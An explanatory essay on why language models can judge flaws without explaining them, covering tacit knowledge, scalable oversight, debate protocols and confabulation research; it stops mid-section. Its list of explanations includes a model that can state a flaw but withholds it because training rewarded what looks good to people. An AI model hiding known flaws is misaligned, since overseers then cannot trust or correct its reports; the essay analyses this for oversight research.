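# When a model can tell something is wrong but cannot explain why

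## What it means to spot a flaw without explaining it

A language model can judge whether a summary, a proof or a piece of code is correct, or which of two versions is better, and it can also write out what is wrong. But a model may pick out flawed answers fairly reliably and still fail to state the flaws. The difference between these two abilities, which OpenAI researchers measured in 2022, is called the discriminator–critique gap.

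*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software security. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, correctly labelled a C function vulnerable. The bug was in a call to strncpy, a routine that copies text between places in memory, which read past the end of the data it should have been copying. In its explanation, however, the model attributed the danger to a different line, a call to sprintf (which writes formatted text into memory), and described the faulty strncpy call as "good practice". Lu and colleagues point out that a developer working from that explanation would probably fix sprintf and leave the bug in place.

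The model may have picked up on the real bug without being able to put it into words. Or it may have wrongly taken sprintf to be the danger, and got the verdict right only because the function happened to contain another bug. We can't tell which from a single case, and a reviewer that condemns nearly everything will be right about nearly all broken code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports this problem with models reviewing Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset was wrong, but the defect they cited was a legal construct, and neither mentioned the reset. GPT-4.1 also rejected more than half of the correct modules in the same test, so its verdict on the broken one isn't much evidence that it had detected anything.

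Discrimination means judging whether an answer is flawed, or which of two answers is better, without giving a reason. It counts as an ability only if the judge passes sound answers as well as failing bad ones. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, specific enough for someone else to check. The remark about sprintf is a critique, though a wrong one, whereas "this code has memory problems" is too vague to be one. A rationale is any reason a person or model gives for a verdict, whether or not that reason influenced the verdict.

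### Four abilities and two gaps

Someone who works on that C function might be able to write a safe version of it, judge whether a given version is safe, point to the line at fault, or explain what goes wrong on that line in enough detail that a colleague can confirm it without redoing the review. These are four separate abilities, and having one guarantees little about the others.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models that solve maths word problems well do worse at finding the wrong step in a student's attempt, even when given a correct solution. In *RepoDebug* (2025), a set of debugging tasks on whole code repositories, models were generally better at generating a plausible fix than at identifying the bug's location. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou found models writing proofs with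 invalid steps that the same models rejected when shown those steps on their own.

A model can also find the right sentence but fail to judge whether it is wrong. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), 15 models read pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one test set, when a model called both notes in a pair erroneous, it had cited both the wrong and the correct version of the relevant sentence 38% of the time on average.

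Explaining a flaw usually includes locating it, because a critic has to say where the flaw is and what is wrong there. Omissions are an exception. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a summary of a story set inside the game Minecraft is criticized for not mentioning that the setting is a video game, a flaw that can't be traced to any particular sentence in the summary.

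The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that may be more accurate on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" This is a factual gap, similar to the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. The paper distinguishes it from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one, and from aesthetic gaps, where someone can recognise great prose but can't write any.

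Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout training whether the models could verify and produce them. The models learned to verify the facts first, and for a while they could do so well above chance while almost never producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a similar gap on a computational problem. Models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, without learning to construct them.

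Saunders and colleagues describe the discriminator–critique gap roughly as the distance between a model's ability to recognise flaws and its ability to articulate them to humans. The gap does not measure how well the model produces answers. Their example is that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may be unable to explain why a certain photo shows a cat and not a dog. The gap is positive when a model recognises more flawed answers than it can explain.

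Either gap can be large while the other is close to zero. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a big network can be extremely hard, but the fault in a bad proposal is easy to state, such as a missing link between two points or a point the route skips. Native speakers, by contrast, easily produce grammatical sentences and notice at once when a sentence sounds wrong, yet many could not state the rule it breaks. Some examples involve both gaps. Davidson and colleagues give an aesthetic one, in which people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but can neither explain it nor match it.

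The two gaps also have different practical consequences. A developer can exploit a generation–verification gap by having a model generate many answers and keep the ones it judges best, which can close the gap, as Saunders and colleagues note. A discriminator–critique gap doesn't interfere with this procedure, which needs only the model's verdicts, but it makes it harder for a person to learn what those verdicts are based on.

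### How a model gives a verdict and how it writes a critique

At each step a language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and converts the scores into probabilities. To get a verdict, researchers put a yes/no question to the model and look at a single step. Saunders and colleagues asked whether an answer contained flaws and used the quantity

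```
score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])
```

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score also equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", known as the logit margin. A margin of zero gives 0.5, and a margin of about 1.1 gives 0.75. The calculation includes no reason for the score. A reward model can work without the words "Yes" and "No". It takes in an answer and outputs a score, which developers use to train another model.

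A model has to write a critique one token at a time, with each choice depending on the ones before it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier than generation partly because a true/false decision is a choice between a few tokens, while difficulty compounds along a sequence. The same reasoning applies to critiques. Raw accuracies for verdicts and critiques are also hard to compare, because random guessing gets half of all yes/no verdicts right but almost never picks the correct complaint.

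Order matters too. Saunders and colleagues placed both tasks in one format, in which the model first gets the passage, the question and the answer, then a yes/no slot for whether any criticism applies, and then space for the criticism itself. When they wanted a critique they filled in the slot with "Yes", so the model had to produce an objection even to a perfect answer. In Mahmud's default format the model likewise gives its verdict first and a short reason afterwards. Text that comes after a verdict can't have produced it, and sometimes it contradicts it. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, returned the verdict "correct" for one circuit and then wrote, in the reason, that the circuit computed the wrong logical function and was buggy. (Models that work through a problem before answering are different, since their earlier text can at least influence the verdict.)

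Asking a model to explain its verdict can change that verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models correct programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of them when the prompt asked only for yes or no, and 58.5% when it also asked for a brief explanation afterward. Since the verdict was still meant to come first, the request itself seems to have made the model stricter. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate barely changed. A study that takes verdicts from one prompt and critiques from another may therefore be comparing responses made under somewhat different standards.

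Developers can train verdicts and critiques separately because they need different data. Training a model to give verdicts requires only labeled answers. Each label carries very little information; Saunders and colleagues note that people typically spend several minutes comparing two answers to produce a single bit. Any cue that tends to accompany flawed answers will help a model predict these labels, even one like sloppy layout that wouldn't help someone fix the answer. For critiques, people have to write criticisms for the model to imitate or judge whether the model's own criticisms are valid. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI took the second approach, using human feedback to train CriticGPT to write comments on problems in code.

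Training a model on labels alone does not penalize it for bad reasons. Lu and colleagues observe that training for vulnerability detection typically rewards the correct label rather than the correct analysis, and that testing often has the same defect. *RealCritic* (2025) documents this defect in CriticBench, an earlier test of critique-writing that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is right, so some poor critiques score well.

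### Why supervisors want critiques

Developers train models partly on human judgments of their outputs, and on hard tasks those judgments go wrong. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the danger that models may learn to give outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check unaided. The work can be hard to check because it requires expertise or simply because there is too much of it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said the aim was to make people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's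 ability to produce it.

Critiques are attractive because checking a stated fault is usually easier than finding one. Suppose a model proposes true/false values for a few hundred variables that are meant to satisfy a thousand short logical conditions. Without a critique, a person has to check the conditions until one fails, or check all thousand if none does. If a critique identifies one condition as violated, the person only has to check the handful of variables in it. Something similar seems to hold for ordinary prose, since people in OpenAI's experiment found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries when they had model-written critiques.

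Trębacz and colleagues write down what a reported finding is worth to the person who receives it:

```
P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm
```

Here C_saved is the cost that catching the bug avoids, and the other two are the costs of checking the report and of being misled by it. Suppose a bug would cost ten hours, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and a false alarm does one hour of damage. With a critique that takes a quarter of an hour to check, the report is worth about seven and a half hours. With a bare verdict that sends someone off on an eight-hour search, it is worth slightly less than nothing, although the reviewer is exactly as accurate as before. (The figures are invented; the point is how much hangs on the middle term.)

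That calculation applies to reviewers that serve people. For the automated checks that score a model's code during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept a good deal of over-sensitivity, and they treat the reviewer that developers use as a separate training task. A reward model can be useful in training without ever explaining a score, but the lack of explanation becomes a problem when someone needs to know what the model is rewarding.

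A critique only helps this much if it names the real flaw. Confirming the stated fault shows a person that the answer is flawed, but finding that the fault isn't there tells them very little about the answer. A colleague who looked into the sprintf complaint and decided it was harmless could easily have approved the C function, dismissing a correct warning because the reason given for it was wrong.

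### The comparison with human experts

People also make correct judgments that they can't justify. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) includes the example of a familiar face, which people recognize at a glance even though any description they could give would fit millions of others.

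The gap between spotting a flaw and explaining it may or may not be the same kind of thing in language models as in human experts, and the answer matters for oversight that relies on written explanations. If a model's unexplained verdicts resemble an experienced doctor's hunches, they may deserve some trust without reasons, and pressing for reasons may only produce invented ones. If the gap exists because training rewarded labels and never explanations, training on critiques might close it. If the verdicts rest on surface cues or a tendency to reject most things, there may be no hidden insight to put into words.

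## Theories of why recognition can outrun explanation

Writers on tacit knowledge mostly had people in mind, and several of them doubted that machines could have any. Researchers studying debates between AI systems later found a different reason why someone might know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Finding the error can take far more computation than knowing that it exists, so even a perfectly articulate reasoner could be unable to locate it.

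### Polanyi: attending from the clues to the whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, starts from perception. If someone looks at their finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it gets closer, which doesn't happen in ordinary sight. The paper hides things that people normally see from the corner of the eye. These help keep the finger's apparent size constant, although people don't pay attention to them. Polanyi calls them marginal clues, because a person could look at them directly. Other clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, are subliminal, and a person can't experience them in themselves.

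On Polanyi's account, people attend *from* the clues *to* the thing. Someone who recognises a face relies on its features but attends to the face, and relying on a feature doesn't guarantee being able to identify it. Polanyi's experimental evidence comes from a study in which people received electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. They soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, yet they couldn't identify the syllables when asked.

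Teaching doesn't remove the difficulty. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Their teachers can show them examples, but the students have to discover for themselves what to look for, and afterwards they can't explain it to anyone either.

Paying attention to the clues that guide a skilled performance can spoil it, as when a pianist concentrates on their fingers and falters. If judging answers worked the same way, asking a model for reasons would sometimes make its verdicts worse. GPT-4o rejected more correct programs when Jin and Chen asked it for an explanation, but this could also happen if the request made it apply a stricter standard.

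Polanyi accepts that the rule can be written down. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but this rule is useless for learning to ride. A critique could be useless in the same way. A complete list of the numbers inside a model that led it to reject the C function would be explicit, but the developer still wouldn't know which line to fix.

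The structure of Polanyi's account can carry over to a language model: many inputs jointly settle a judgment, and whatever produces the explanation has no separate access to them. Applying the full account would require first deciding whether models are conscious, because Polanyi held that directing attention from clue to whole is necessarily conscious. (The "attention" mechanism in these models, which lets a network weigh earlier words when processing a later one, has little in common with attention in Polanyi's sense.) Polanyi also rejected the idea of thinking computers, partly because it assumed that mental processes consist of explicitly identifiable steps. That objection is strong against programs built from hand-written rules but much weaker against a network that learned from examples.

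### Collins: three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, often because nobody has realised that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The long lead from there to the electrode had too much inductance (a resistance to rapid changes in current), and the laser didn't work. Scientists who spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so the laser could work whether or not the builder had thought about inductance. People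 only later explained the difference in terms of inductance.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on human bodies and brains. The rider can't describe it, though scientists may be able to. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it by living in that community. Examples include knowing how to use a language appropriately and knowing which papers a field can ignore.

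The relational kind fits a text-trained model best. A model may know something it could put into words but that no prompt or training has drawn out. That would produce a gap between discrimination and critique, which practice at writing critiques should close. A model can also lack relational knowledge, for example if nobody had written about the capacitor when it was trained. Its verdicts should then suffer as well as its explanations.

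Taken literally, the somatic kind doesn't apply to a system without a body. A reasonable analogue is that a network may compute something it can't describe in text but that researchers could work out by measuring its internal activity. If so, a person might get the explanation from those measurements even when the model couldn't write it.

Collins thinks models lack collective tacit knowledge. His evidence comes from a study in which he sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of detectors. They found it professionally written but recognised it as fringe science and declined to study it further. Their reasons were that they had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had accomplished little, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and something about the style was off. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists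 learn to make such judgments largely by talking within small, closed groups of experts, which models can't join.

However, the physicists did give reasons, and some of them are easy to check. They couldn't give a cut-off, such as how much mutual citation is too much, or a rule for combining the reasons. The case is therefore a weaker example of inexpressible knowledge than Collins and Thorne suggest, though it illustrates well how a verdict can rest on several clues at once.

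Their argument also implies that if models learn what people have written and miss what people only say to each other, they should be good at reciting reasons and poor at unwritten verdicts. That would be a negative discriminator–critique gap. A positive gap, where models recognize flaws better than they explain them, would be easier to account for when training includes experts' verdicts without their reasons, as it does for many reward models. Reading thousands of such verdicts is closer to an apprenticeship than reading textbooks is. CreativePreferences, a collection of human judgments, could be used to test whether models pick up collective tacit knowledge this way.

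### Davies and Budding: a structure behind the behaviour

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge that requires neither a body nor a community. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains that, under this definition, tacit knowledge of a rule lies between explicitly storing the rule and merely behaving as if one followed it. For example, the behaviour of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. The network has tacit knowledge of one of these rules only if something inside it uses the feature named in that rule to identify cats.

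Davies sets three conditions. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: one internal mechanism must handle all the cases that share a pattern. Every route from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris" should pass through the same component. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers.
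- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that belong together must share a property that sends them to that component.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition. They represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single internal pattern. Budding replies that the condition doesn't require an identical pattern. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in a high-dimensional space, and closeness could be enough to send similar inputs down the same processing path.

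For causal systematicity, Budding relies on 2022 experiments by Meng and colleagues. They located a component of GPT-J, an early open model, that seemed to hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they edited it to change Paris to Rome. The edit usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases of the targeted sentence too, and left most unrelated facts alone. If each sentence had its own mechanism, only the targeted sentence should have changed. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases or altered other facts, and Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng and colleagues had found where the fact is stored.

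Even if Budding is right, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense doesn't by itself explain the gap. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds a rule, and a system can hold a rule tacitly and still report it fluently. For example, a model that stores the Eiffel Tower fact in this way can also tell anyone who asks where the tower is. To explain the gap, one would have to add that the mechanism behind the verdict doesn't feed into the critique.

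Davies's definition suggests a way to check this. Researchers could look for a component that responds to a particular bug, such as reading past the end of a buffer (the bug in the C function), alter it, and see whether the model's verdicts change on all code with that bug and on little else. If the critiques didn't change with the verdicts, the model would be judging by one mechanism and explaining by another. Budding also distinguishes structures that people can describe with the right tools from structures that nobody could describe even in principle. A supervisor could get an explanation from the first kind without the model's help.

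### Why Dreyfus and Collins doubt machine expertise

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus spent decades arguing that expertise doesn't consist of following rules. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks a religious expert for the standard by which to recognise piety and gets only examples. Edward Feigenbaum, who built programs from rules that human experts supplied, had the same trouble. Experts would agree with a rule he proposed, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't really true. Feigenbaum concluded that the experts still used rules but were no longer aware of them, as happens with the rules for tying shoes.

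Dreyfus and Dreyfus think that experience gradually replaces rules with a direct sense of what each situation calls for. A learner driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver starts to go by the sound of the engine, which words can't adequately describe. If they are right, an expert who cites a rule may be repeating what they learned as a beginner, and the rule may have played no part in their judgment.

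These objections don't apply to neural networks, which also learn from cases. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) accept that networks can behave intelligently without a theory of the subject, but doubt that they will handle new cases as human experts do. Two networks may agree on tens of thousands of training examples and then respond completely differently to something new, whereas human experts tend to agree even though each has learned from different experiences. They conclude that a network would generalise in ways people find reasonable only if it shared the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation.

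In an experiment that bears on that claim, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a variant of the Monty Hall problem in April 2025. In the original problem, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats, and the host opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. Ten people answered the same question and explained their answers, and all ten raised the possibility that the contestant would now rather have a goat.

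Twenty models from many companies gave the same answer to a new puzzle rather than scattering as Dreyfus and Dreyfus feared, although their training text must have overlapped a great deal. Their answer overlooked what every one of those people noticed, so agreement among networks doesn't show that they generalise as people do.

The experiment is weak evidence about machine expertise in general. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes", which was also the models' answer. They had also just explained the original puzzle to the participants, who may therefore have been looking for a twist. And they predict that later models will handle the puzzle once people have written about it, so success on this puzzle can't count against their theory. A fairer test would use new puzzles for every generation of models.

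Collins and Thorne concede that changes in design and training can improve models, that people can feed expert judgments into them during training, and that a model could one day learn by listening in on an expert group, much as Collins did. So their objection is mainly to what current models learn from. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add a reason to check verdicts on unfamiliar cases before treating them as expert hunches. Neither objection rules out a network that recognises a flaw without being able to explain it.

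### When the evidence is many weak cues

A simple calculation shows how a judge could recognise flaws well but have almost nothing useful to say about them. Suppose that half of a set of answers are flawed, and that each of 100 cues, such as an odd variable name or a missing comment in code, appears in 55% of flawed answers and 45% of sound ones. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each group, so the presence of one does not change the probability of the others.

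A flawed answer then contains 55 cues on average and a sound answer 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 in both cases. The best policy is to call an answer flawed when it has more than 50 cues, and to guess when it has exactly 50. Since 50 is about one standard deviation from either average, the accuracy is

```
Φ(5 / √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45)) = Φ(1.005) ≈ 0.84
```

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Counting all the cues therefore gives the right verdict about 84% of the time.

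Suppose the judge has to explain, and names one cue. A listener who knows only whether that cue is present will be right 55% of the time. With five cues the listener will be right 59% of the time, and with 25 cues, 69%. To get the full 84%, the listener needs all 100 cues and has to be told to count them.

Even 55% is too high unless the judge reports on a cue chosen in advance. A judge who looks for something to criticize will find around 45 cues in a typical sound answer, so the listener learns almost nothing from hearing that one of them is present. Any prompt that requires a model to produce an objection carries this risk.

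Polanyi's clues and the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper work in much the same way, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on consciousness. But the calculation shows only that a gap between recognition and explanation is possible. Real cues overlap, because sloppy names and missing comments tend to come from the same hurried programmer. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.1 within each group of answers, accuracy from counting cues would fall from 84% to around 62%. The cues also aren't flaws themselves. A judge that relies on them has detected that an answer resembles flawed answers, so it may be unable to describe the actual bug because it hasn't identified one.

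### When finding the flaw is too hard

In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer so that a person can judge who is right without examining the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large change to a program. One debater claims that a function returns the wrong value, the other traces through it to defend it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is installed. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

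Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and therefore that at least one step is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

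Prime numbers are a clear example, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work on numbers hundreds of digits long, while factoring the product of two large random primes is so hard that RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

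Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime. The debater divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor. Both sides have run the test and know that at least one assertion is false. The honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the honest debater picks an interval anyway, the dishonest one splits it into ten smaller intervals, makes the same assertion about each, and repeats this for every further pick. An honest debater who could always pick correctly could use the same procedure to factor the number.

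The honest debater can still give a good reason, "This number fails a primality test," which anyone with a computer can confirm. But the debater can't locate the error in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing primality. Their physics arguments posed a harder problem. Honest and dishonest ones were both long and depended on many steps, so a judge had no obvious way to tell them apart.

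Experts may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts may make the reasoning short, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI. An argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may become infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. So a critic can know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to give a critique that the person judging it can check.

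### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer, which first appeared in 2025, is to stop asking the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for those claims. In outline, the debate runs like this:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the statement under debate is true.
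2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the statement into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. The prover gains points if these show that the earlier figure was wrong in the direction the prover said, and loses points if they show the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the statement under debate.
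5. At the bottom, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities and settles the last round of points.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while specifying that exactly one is false. The second part matters because ten independent claims at 90% would all be true about 35% of the time, which would suggest that the number might well be prime. The prover cannot locate the factor either, so the claim it picks will probably be true, and the estimator's 90% will be off by only a tenth. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. Points depend on the size of the error, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator can win by reporting that something is wrong without identifying which part.

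Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a certain expected score if its argument meets two conditions. They also prove that if a prover often gives wrong answers, an estimator that needs only moderately more computation than the prover can hold it to a lower average score, even when the prover's arguments break both conditions.

The conditions are that some AI debater can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim an error probability of ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means the conclusion is less sensitive to errors. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most did has a ρ of 4. The same calculation gives a ρ of 11 for the claim that most of 100 cues are present when 55 are. A proof with 100 steps that must all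 be right has a ρ of 100.

Stability matters because the estimator's strategy against the false claim about primes works equally well against a true one. The estimator could give every step of a correct 100-step proof a 99% chance of being right and insist that exactly one is wrong. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so an honest prover would find it almost impossible to show that any particular one was mistaken. The protocol rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are correct, which is safer than accepting false ones but excludes a lot of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with formal proof software and keeping the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

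Several other assumptions limit the result's practical use. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one can't be run because it needs the true answers. Training would have to find such an estimator another way. The human judgments at the bottom of the debate also have to be right, and the guarantees hold on average over many questions, so any single debate can go wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

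Even if all the assumptions hold, the debate produces a score that developers can train on but no critique, so anyone repairing the program would still have to find the bug.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

Besides many weak cues and flaws that are too hard to find, another possible explanation for the gap is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany flaws in the training data but has nothing to do with them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell a legend about an army network that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It failed on new photographs, and someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. Budding describes a real case, in which an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. Shortcuts differ from weak cues only in degree, but verdicts based on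 a shortcut deserve less trust because a single cue can easily be missing from new data, whereas many weak cues are unlikely to disappear together.

A badly set output threshold can create a gap even when no knowledge is missing. Suppose the judge who counts cues calls an answer flawed only when it has 60 or more cues. The counts are as informative as before, but the judge now catches about 18% of flawed answers and describes the rest as fine. A model would behave the same way if its logit margins separated good answers from bad ones but nearly all fell on the NO side. Researchers can test for this by moving the cut-off.

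A model may recognise a flaw but be unable to explain it because it has only practised giving verdicts, in which case it could learn to write critiques through training. Alternatively, the model may already be able to explain the flaw but withhold the explanation, a behaviour it could learn from training that rewards whatever looks good to people. Under either explanation, critiques should improve after a change in training, so improvement alone can't distinguish between them. If the model is withholding, whether it explains the flaw should also depend on what it stands to gain by staying silent.

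More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and the predictions below are tendencies.

| Explanation | Why verdicts outrun critiques | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak cues | The verdict adds up small signals, none of which says much alone | Accuracy falls gradually as researchers remove cues; no short reason lets a listener match the model's verdicts |
| Hardness of locating the flaw | Knowing that a flaw exists takes much less computation than finding it | The gap grows with the length of the answer and shrinks with more time to search; a hint about where to look helps a lot |
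| Badly set output threshold | The scores separate flawed from sound answers, but most fall on the same side of the cut-off | Moving the cut-off improves verdicts without retraining; critiques improve when the prompt takes a flaw for granted |
| Lack of training in critique | Training supplied verdicts without reasons | A moderate amount of practice narrows the gap, including on kinds of flaw that the practice left out |
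| Shortcut unrelated to the flaw | Some irrelevant feature accompanied flaws in the training data | Verdicts follow the feature when researchers separate it from the flaw; critique training can't draw out the real flaw from these verdicts |
| Withholding | The model can state the flaw, but training has rewarded leaving it out | Critiques improve sharply when the incentives change; the model's internal activity identifies the flaw even when its text doesn't |

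## Laboratory experiments on what people can say about their own judgments

Psychologists use the term verbal report for what people say about their own thinking, either during a task or afterwards. In everyday life these reports are hard to check, because nobody else knows what influenced the person. Experimenters can check them by controlling the influences themselves, for example by showing an extra detail to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If that half judges differently from the other half, the detail caused the difference. The experimenters can then ask participants for their reasons and see whether anyone mentions the detail.

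People may be unable to explain a judgment, as when someone recognises a face but can't describe it. Or they may sincerely give an explanation that doesn't describe what produced the judgment, which psychologists call confabulation.

### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

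In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. That pair made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these answers were not much better than guesses. For some pairs, no students reported an influence, and for others, the number who reported one was more than twice the number the pair could have influenced.

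People also said they were influenced by things that seemed to make no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Omitting it had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact.

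Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier would then walk past and casually set a cord swinging, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord as well, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and the real one hadn't.

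According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Their answers come from theories they share with everyone around them. If so, outsiders should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long application file for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen any file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

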